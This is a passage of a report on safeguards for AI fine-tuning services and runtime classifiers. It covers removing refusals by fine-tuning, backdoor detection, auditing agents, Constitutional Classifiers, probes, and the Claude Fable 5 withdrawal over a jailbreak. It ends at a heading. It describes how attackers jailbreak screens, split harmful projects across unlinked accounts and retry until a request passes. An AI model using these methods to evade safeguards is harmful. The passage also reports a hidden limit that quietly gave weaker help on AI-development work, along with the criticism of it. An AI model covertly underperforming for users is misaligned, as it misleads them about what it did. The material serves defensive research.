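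But "the same risks" is too strong. OpenAI still ran the attacker's fine-tuned copy and could read every request to it, block its answers or delete it, while Meta had no such powers over a Llama model on someone else's computer.

Those powers help only if the provider uses them, and in 2023 OpenAI's safeguards did not stop the experiment. By 2025 OpenAI's fine-tuning service seems to have changed. Fraser and colleagues used it to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, and the model then fulfilled fewer harmful requests than it had before fine-tuning, while every open model in their study fulfilled more. They saw in the training log that OpenAI had run a safety evaluation, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had protected the model during training or was screening its answers afterwards. The result is therefore better evidence about the whole service than about the model's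 refusals.

OpenAI also monitored how the researchers used the fine-tuned model. Partway through the study, it warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten questions in their test set. OpenAI did not mention the test's requests about terrorism and other crimes, though the model may have refused those. A provider can therefore monitor a fine-tuned model, but its monitoring may pick up less serious misuse first.

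According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, on 13 September 2024 the company shut down the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo used in the experiment, but let customers keep using copies they had already fine-tuned. It scheduled those copies for shutdown on 23 October 2026, along with GPT-4, the experiment's judge. By November, OpenAI no longer listed any of them among its upcoming retirements. By contrast, anyone who downloaded Llama-2-7b-Chat and trained away its refusals can keep using the result as long as they have the file.

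## Defending a fine-tuning service, and OpenAI's decision to close its own

A provider that sells fine-tuning runs the training on its own computers, so it has several chances to stop a customer from removing a model's refusals. It can turn the customer away, reject the data, change how the training works, test the finished model, or screen its outputs.

### Vetting the customer

OpenAI has at times sold fine-tuning only to customers whose identity it had checked. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* reports that the company offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, a reasoning model, to verified organisations. In this kind of training, the customer supplies a program that scores the model's answers, instead of a file of answers for the model to imitate.

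Vetting customers lets a provider identify who is responsible for a fine-tuning job and connect it to the customer's other jobs. It can't show how the training will change the model. A malicious customer may have a real company, and an honest customer can weaken a model's refusals by accident.

### Screening the uploaded examples

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and checks the training data before each fine-tuning job. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds material above a set severity. The list has no category for hacking or fraud. OpenAI also rejects files in which too many examples violate its policies.

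This kind of check can catch openly harmful data, but it judges an example's content, which may reveal little about the effect of training on it. *GradShield* (2026) found that OpenAI's moderation scores completely failed to separate a dataset that changed the model's persona from ordinary datasets. *GradShield*'s own score, which estimates how much training on an example would damage the model's safety, was generally higher for the harmful datasets, including the persona-changing one.

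*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) showed that checks on individual examples can miss harmful training. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, FAR.AI, July 2025) reported that fine-tuning could still remove refusals from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models.

A stricter filter would also block more legitimate customers, and some already complain. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a customer building a classifier reports that Microsoft rejected its data for violent content. The customer said it needed those examples, and it already had permission to change the filters on the finished model. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that OpenAI rejected a file as unsafe although OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged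 none of the examples.

The minimum size of a training file doesn't protect these services either. OpenAI and Microsoft both accept as few as ten examples, and ten were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023. Microsoft tells customers that so few examples will not noticeably influence a model's responses, which may be true for the tasks those customers intend.

### Changing how the training works

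A provider can also try to make refusals survive whatever data the customer uploads. It might mix in examples of refusals, or limit how far the weights can move. In a simple version of the second approach, training minimises this quantity:

loss = loss on the customer's examples + λ × (distance between the new and original weights)²

A larger λ keeps the model closer to the original but makes it harder for the model to learn what the customer is paying for.

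*SPARD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between fitting the model to the customer's examples and correcting it so that it still behaves acceptably on a set of safe examples. It selects safe examples that are relevant to the customer's task but also varied. In tests with mathematics and science questions under four attacks, SPARD had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences compared, and the models remained accurate at their tasks.

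These methods don't reveal the customer's intentions, and they seem to work better against accidents than against attackers. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested freezing some of the model's parameters as a defence. Freezing them helped when harmful examples had got into the data by accident, but not when an attacker controlled how much of the data was harmful.

One explanation, from *Safety Anchor* (2026), is that a large model has so many parameters that training can usually restore the harmful behaviour through another combination of them that stays within the limits.

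Longer training can also weaken defences. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defences on four open models by continuing to train the models for three passes over harmful data. Most weakened, although one kept harmful answers rare on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. Unlike the publisher of an open model, a provider can limit how long customers train. But OpenAI and Microsoft have both let customers continue fine-tuning their own fine-tuned models, so a limit has to count earlier jobs too.

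The choice of training method may already help. Microsoft uses LoRA, which did less accidental damage in Guo and colleagues' experiments, although Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* gives speed and cost as the reasons for using it.

### Testing the model before release

After training, the provider can ask the new model harmful questions before releasing it to the customer. OpenAI tests 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail, and tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and checks for the same four kinds of harm that it looks for in the training data, using thresholds that customers can't change.

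Of the five defences, testing the model's behaviour works best against accidental damage, because it does not depend on the data looking suspicious. It would have a good chance of catching a school chatbot that had stopped refusing dangerous requests. It is less reliable against a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, because the model can pass a test that never uses the trigger.

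Test results can also change for reasons unrelated to the customer. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reports that a model failed OpenAI's test although an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. OpenAI replied that it had released an update to prevent this.

### Screening later answers

Once the model is in use, the provider can see what people ask it and what it writes back. When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o, it said it would keep running automated safety tests on customers' models and monitor how the models were used (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). Microsoft blocks prompts and answers above a severity threshold by default, but lets customers reconfigure these filters.

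Fine-tuning a model does not weaken a separate classifier that checks its answers, so this defence can still work after the others have failed. It can detect actual misuse, which none of the earlier checks can. However, it acts only once someone has begun to use the fine-tuned model. If it checks each exchange separately, it may also miss a harmful project spread over many innocent-looking requests.

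### Combining the evidence

Each of these checks covers only part of the evidence. The persona data in the 2023 experiment looked harmless, but the model trained on it answered dangerous requests. A provider can examine together the whole dataset, the model before and after training, and the account's history.

Even a weak sign of harm in each example can add up across a dataset. Suppose harmful examples score, on average, 0.2 standard deviations higher than ordinary ones on some measure. That difference is far too small to judge a single example by. But the average of 400 independent examples has a standard error of 1/√400, or 0.05 standard deviations, so the average of 400 harmful examples would be about four standard errors above the ordinary average. Real datasets would give a weaker signal, because their examples resemble one another and harmless datasets also differ in their averages.

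*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested a way of combining evidence. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, had tools to read the training data, question the model being fine-tuned before and after training, and run the 2023 experiment's test of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt that test to anything suspicious it found in the data. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

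The researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune eight malicious GPT models, based on attacks from earlier research, and five harmless ones. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how many audits of malicious models led to a correct detection when the researchers allowed false alarms in 1% or 5% of the audits of harmless models.

| Evidence available to the agent | Detected, 1% false positives | Detected, 5% false positives |
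|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions and adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

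At a 1% false-positive rate, the agent with the most tools detected 56.2% of attacks, more than twice as many as it did from the training data alone. It caught every kind of attack at least some of the time, but adding a tool did not always help. The 56.2% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Each row includes only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% rate means a single false alarm. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, detection with the same tools fell to 6.2%.

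Repeating the audit made the results more reliable. In another experiment, a second agent reviewed ten audits before giving a final score. Using only the training data and questions to the models, this method detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

Even a 1% false-positive rate could be a burden for a large service. If 20 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, an agent with a 56.2% detection rate would catch about 11 of them and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs. About nine in ten flagged jobs would be harmless, so the provider would need a further review before blocking anyone.

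Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. One of the harmless models, trained on text in Kashmiri, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues counted a high score for it as a mistake because its training was not malicious, but a provider might still want to know about those failures. The researchers also acknowledge that attackers could often evade their agent.

Other researchers look for signs of tampering in the model itself. *CANARY* (2026) compares a model before and after fine-tuning and needs no labelled examples of harmful behaviour. In tests on four model architectures, where 1% of the training data was harmful, it scored every contaminated model higher than every clean one (an AUROC of 1.000).

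In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights. It flagged 40 of 47 models with a backdoor (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). The backdoors were all similar, each replacing one web address with another. When the instructions described that replacement as intended, the language model flagged only one of the 47.

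*Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method that uses the change in weights to monitor a model while it runs. The method flagged 93% to 100% of backdoor uses the first time they occurred, with a false positive rate below 1%.

These rates may not hold when customers choose their own training settings. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that found every backdoor in its tests but also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller adjustments to the weights than usual. Correcting for the overall size of the weight change removed both false alarms.

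None of these experiments used a customer's account history, which could show whether the customer kept submitting new versions of data the provider had rejected. Microsoft's safety evaluation keeps only the final decision on whether a model may be released, so it would provide little information for a later check.

### OpenAI's wind-down

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. Organisations that had never used the service lost access at once. On 2 July, OpenAI stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. They can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models.

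By then, customers already had few models to choose from. They could train GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions on example answers, and o4-mini by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning lists no GPT-5 model. Microsoft sells many of the same models on a different schedule, described in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a February post on the company's blog.

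| Base model | OpenAI's shutdown date for fine-tuned versions | Microsoft's planned shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | One year after training ends |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | One year after training ends |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | One year after training ends |

A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 through OpenAI on the last possible day will be able to use the resulting model for about a week, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer.

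OpenAI gave a commercial reason for the closure. In an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), it said newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. According to the email, customers can now get what they want more cheaply and quickly by writing better prompts, and OpenAI was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The email as quoted does not mention safety. A year earlier, OpenAI had recommended fine-tuning to businesses as the "tailored option".

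The closure still removes one way to strip a closed model of its refusals, but it does little to protect OpenAI's strongest models, because customers could never fine-tune those. The models still available for fine-tuning in 2026 dated from 2025 or earlier.

### What customers can still fine-tune

Several other companies continued to sell fine-tuning after OpenAI's announcement. In May 2026, Microsoft offered it for GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, and for GPT-5 to a restricted group of customers. A month earlier, it had been expanding o4-mini fine-tuning to more regions at lower prices (Microsoft, 2026). Sawers reported in May that business customers could also fine-tune Gemini models through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock.

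Some of the risk therefore moves to these companies, including the risk from OpenAI's own models. Someone who can no longer fine-tune GPT-4.1 at OpenAI may still be able to do so at Microsoft, where protection depends on Microsoft's checks.

Customers can also choose an open model. Microsoft's list in May included Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen-32B, Mistral's Ministral-3B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Like the provider of a closed model, a company that hosts open models can vet customers, screen data and test the results. Microsoft's description of its safety evaluation, however, names only OpenAI's models. A customer who is refused can also download the same weights and train them elsewhere, with no one checking the data or the finished model.

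Honest customers may also fine-tune open models on their own computers, to save money or for convenience. If they accidentally weaken a model's refusals, they will have to discover the damage themselves.

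## Constitutional Classifiers: screening requests and answers as the model runs

A separate classifier can still block an answer after a model's refusals have failed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such classifiers and what happened when people tried to defeat them. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, because an untrained person would need detailed, reliable help with most of the steps in making a chemical or biological weapon.

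### From written rules to trained classifiers

Anthropic starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals. It allows high-school chemistry, common medicines and household products. It also treats requests about counterfeit money or computer viruses as harmless, because these classifiers cover only chemical weapons.

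A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for each category. Anthropic creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also adds harmless text from contractors. To cover a new danger, it can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real cases of misuse.

When the researchers left out the examples of allowed content, the classifiers stopped far fewer jailbreaks at the same rate of false positives. A classifier that can't recognise harmless chemistry needs a higher threshold to avoid blocking it, which lets more attacks through.

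One classifier reads the request before the model answers. Another reads the answer as the model produces it and estimates, after each token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. Training minimises this quantity:

loss = λ × (loss for predicting the next token) + sum over positions *t* of the error in *p*(*t*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the estimated probability of harm after *t* tokens. The error at that position is −ln *p*(*t*) if the whole answer is harmful and −ln(1 − *p*(*t*)) if it is harmless. Errors at every position count, so the classifier's total error is lower the earlier it recognises a harmful answer. The service cuts the answer off as soon as the estimate passes a threshold, so honest users can read the answer as it is written instead of waiting for a check at the end.

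The user may still see something dangerous before the classifiers stop an answer. In a test with 10,000 jailbroken answers, the classifiers blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases the part already visible was harmful.

### The 2025 tests and the public challenge

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and the strongest results are split between them. One, a prototype, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could extract answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

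The prototype was evidence that classifiers could resist universal jailbreaks, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have sold it.

The later version covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers trained on many more examples of harmless content. In tests, computer-generated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

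Testing against a fixed set of attacks can't show what new ones people will invent, so Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

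The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real service it could have fixed weaknesses as people found them. Even so, a group of a few hundred people found a universal jailbreak within a week.

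### Reading the exchange as a whole

The 2025 design judged the request and the answer separately, so it could miss attacks in which each looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This made the system harder to defeat but 50% more expensive to run.

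To reduce the computation needed, the researchers arranged classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a second check. In the first cascade, about 10% of traffic reached the larger classifier.

They then replaced the small classifier with an activation probe. As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

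score at token *t* = *w* · *a*(*t*) + *b*

where *a*(*t*) is the list of activations, *w* the weights and *b* a constant. A higher score means that the activations look more like those the model produces in harmful exchanges. Since one odd token can produce a high score, the system uses a running average.

The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already calculated. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

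In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combined both scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combined score works better than either score alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

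| Design | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needs, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4. The gain in security is less certain, because one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is hard to distinguish from two in 226,000. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, using automated tools and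 considerable effort.

Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two rates come from different systems that covered different subjects. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

### Probes on Gemini

Google DeepMind trained similar probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read every request.

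Long inputs were the main difficulty for the probes. A user can send Gemini up to about a million tokens, such as several code repositories, with a short harmful request among them. A simple probe that averages its scores over all the tokens missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs, because the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose each harmless token scores −1 and each of 50 harmful tokens scores +5. The average is +2 in a text of 100 tokens but about −0.997 in one of 100,000, so the probe doesn't flag the request.

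Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution but creates many false alarms, because a longer text has more chances to contain a harmless token that scores highly. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected uses the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless inputs, although they had trained it only on short inputs. Training on long inputs would have cost about 22 times as much.

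Like Anthropic, they got the best results from a cascade. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since added misuse probes to the Gemini service.

The selected probe did much worse when another model had disguised the harmful requests as stories. It missed 42% of them, while Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

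### Ten million requests a day

In a popular service, even a low error rate can block many harmless requests. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If its screen catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest, it would stop 95 harmful requests and about 40,000 harmless ones each day.

harmful requests stopped = 0.95 × 100 = 95

harmless requests stopped = 0.004 × 9,999,900 ≈ 40,000

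Only about one blocked request in 420 is harmful, even though the screen is right more than 99% of the time. If the provider cuts the false-positive rate to 0.05%, it blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, and about one blocked request in 54 is harmful. Catching all 100 harmful requests instead of 95 would hardly change that ratio. Because harmful requests are so rare, the false-positive rate determines nearly all of the burden on honest customers, and a single block is weak evidence against the person who triggered it.

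The five harmful requests that get through may also understate the danger, because an attacker can try again. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, as in the earlier jailbreak example, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, over 20 tries and about 90% over 45.

This calculation assumes the provider ignores failed attempts. On average, the attacker triggers 19 blocks for every success. If the provider logs blocks and suspends an account after the third, the chance of getting at least one answer from that account falls to 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. A project that needs 30 separate answers would trigger about 570 blocks and so use up about 190 accounts.

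A strict three-block rule would also punish honest customers. Someone who sends 100 harmless requests a day would trigger about 12 blocks a month at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, and one or two at 0.05%. The provider would do better to track the share of each user's requests that the screen blocks, which is 95% for the attacker in this example and less than 1% for the honest customer. A low false-positive rate helps security as well as convenience, because it makes repeated blocks stronger evidence of an attack.

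Real attempts are not independent, however, because someone who has found a universal jailbreak can ask one question after another without triggering the screen. The provider's best chance to notice is therefore during the search for the jailbreak. The automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 got past Anthropic's classifiers, but *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that developing it took 660,000 queries and set off many flags. Anthropic has suggested investigating users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, which could expose such a search before it succeeds.

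Sharma and colleagues roughly estimated how much partial protection helps when a project has many steps. They imagined a process with 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and assumed that someone using an unprotected model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at each. They assumed that with the classifiers, the person would have a 60% chance at each step of getting an equally good answer and a 40% chance of getting a half-detailed one, which would work only half the time. The average chance of success per step falls to 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 falls from about 8% to 0.0002%.

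The researchers call this estimate an illustration. Its weakest assumption is that a failed step ends the project, since a real attacker could ask a follow-up question and repeat the step. Suspending accounts makes that harder, so the estimate is more believable for a service that acts on its logs than for one that only blocks individual answers.

### What retraining can repair

Anthropic says it can quickly adapt its rules to new attacks, though it gives no timetable. An update mostly involves generating examples and training a small classifier, so a few days seems plausible. This speed is an advantage over changing the main model, but it helps much more with some weaknesses than with others.

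Classifiers are most likely to block honest users when they make dual-use requests. The classifiers that raised the overall refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points blocked another 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions. They also blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in a graduate-level science test, compared with 1.5% in an easier one. In security, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 6.7% of harmless questions that resembled attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14%.

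A provider can reduce these errors by adding wrongly blocked subjects to the list of allowed content and retraining the screen. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on chemistry at the same level of protection. But retraining can't distinguish a researcher from an attacker who sends the same words. The provider then has to decide how much legitimate work to block for a safety margin, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5, or find out more about who is asking.

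An attacker can also split a harmful project into questions that are harmless on their own. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT several separate questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. In the paper's tests, strong models that refused a dangerous question often helped with its parts, and screens that checked one prompt at a time had trouble telling those parts from normal use.

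Retraining such a screen does not solve this, because each question is harmless and many honest people ask it. The provider has to judge a user's requests together. Brown and colleagues found that screens with access to a user's history showed promise. These screens are slower to act, though, because the first few questions may not reveal the project's purpose.

A request history is useful only if the provider knows which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who spread a project over accounts that the provider can't connect. It proves that the provider then can't tell from the request records alone whether several strangers are asking unrelated questions or one person is collecting all the answers.

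Sun and colleagues also showed that a defence can still work if honest users keep long-standing accounts and attackers arrive through new ones, because the provider can be stricter with newcomers. This strictness also blocks honest users when they arrive through new accounts. In either case, an attacker who can retry and see what gets blocked eventually succeeds if the provider must keep false positives low. None of the ten defences they tested stopped the attacks within their limits on false positives. More data of the same kind would not have helped, which is an argument for checking who the customers are or making new accounts costly to obtain.

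Retraining is most useful against new jailbreak techniques. The exchange classifier was a response to attacks on the 2025 design. A cascade lets the provider retrain one part without replacing the others.

A provider that uses probes has to retrain them for each new model anyway, because a probe reads one particular model's activations. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied how much data this takes, using 20 open models and between 32 and a million labelled examples. They measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen pair of examples, one from each class, in the wrong order. For probes that distinguished true statements from false ones in the Qwen2.5 family, the lowest error followed a simple rule:

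lowest error ≈ 0.15 × *N*^−0.22

where *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters. Doubling the size reduces the error by about 14%. Larger models also needed less data. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, needed about 8,200 labelled examples to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, and the largest, with 72 billion, needed about 240.

The same pattern held, with different constants, for Wu and Wei's datasets of jailbreaks and other harmful content. This makes quick retraining more plausible for large commercial models, where a provider might need relatively few examples of a new kind of misuse. It is weaker evidence about attackers who study a particular screen, because the examples were not adapted to the probes.

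The provider must also learn about an attack before it can train against it. Anthropic's researchers had some reason to think that undiscovered attacks would have limited use, because disguising a request often makes the model worse at answering. Cunningham and colleagues examined one attack that cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 49%, and another that cut it to 32%. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that the strongest attack it tested usually got past Anthropic's deployed screen with little loss of the model's ability.

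Even if a cyberattack needs hundreds of exchanges with the model, someone with a working universal jailbreak could finish them in a day or two. If a fix arrives later that week, the attacker already has the answers, so the fix only protects against the next one.

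## Claude Fable 5: withdrawn over a jailbreak and returned with new safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and shut it off three days later, after an order from the US government. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, and officials treated it as a threat to national security. Anthropic retrained a classifier to block the technique and brought the model back on 1 July.

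### A launch with deliberately strict safeguards

Fable 5 belongs to Mythos, Anthropic's most capable class of models. In April, the company had given the first Mythos model to a limited group of network defenders and makers of critical software through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that such models are so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that they could make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper. Glasswing partners therefore got Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, and everyone else got Fable 5.

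Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. At launch, Anthropic rerouted flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. An honest user loses less from rerouting than from a refusal, so the provider can tolerate more false alarms. But rerouting prevents misuse only if the weaker model refuses or can't help much.

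Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores how dangerous each request looks, and the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. If the provider blocks everything above 1.5, it misses 6.7% of harmful requests and blocks 6.7% of harmless ones. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 reduces the share of harmful requests it misses to 0.6%, but raises the share of harmless requests it blocks to 31%.

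The margin also weakens some jailbreaks. If an attacker could make every harmful request in this example look one point safer, 31% would get past the higher cut-off but only 6.7% past the lower one. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than any earlier model's.

In early July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers try to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
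|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
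| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

In Anthropic's early data, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The experimental screen that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.05% of real traffic. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers covered more subjects, but Anthropic had clearly accepted more false alarms this time.

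Before launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. Another partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques with single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none. But Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the model's documentation for the stronger result that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

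With this launch, Anthropic also began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, including those from customers who bought access through another company's cloud. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looked at it. The data helps Anthropic detect attacks and find harmless requests that the classifiers wrongly blocked.

### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic first planned not to tell users when one of Fable's safeguards applied, unlike with the cyber safeguards. This safeguard limited the model's effectiveness for people trying to build advanced language models, including work on pretraining systems and AI chip design. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage describing these limits from the model's 319-page system card.

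The company said it worried about speeding up AI development, especially by competitors whose models might have weaker safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes this reasoning and calls it the damaging part of the safety story. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, also attacked it.

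By 11 June, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards take time to build because they must be robust to users' probing. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and launch it sooner, with very few false positives.

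This argument has some merit, because an attacker who sees a notice that the system has rerouted a request knows the attempt failed and can use that to find one that works. But a hidden limit does more damage than a visible one when the system applies it by mistake. A programmer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model was unable to do better or Anthropic had held it back, and might abandon a sound idea. Anyone who tests the model's abilities has the same problem.

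According to the list of revisions in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, requests about building advanced language models now go to an Opus model, with a notice, as cyber and biology requests do. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions.

### The order of 12 June

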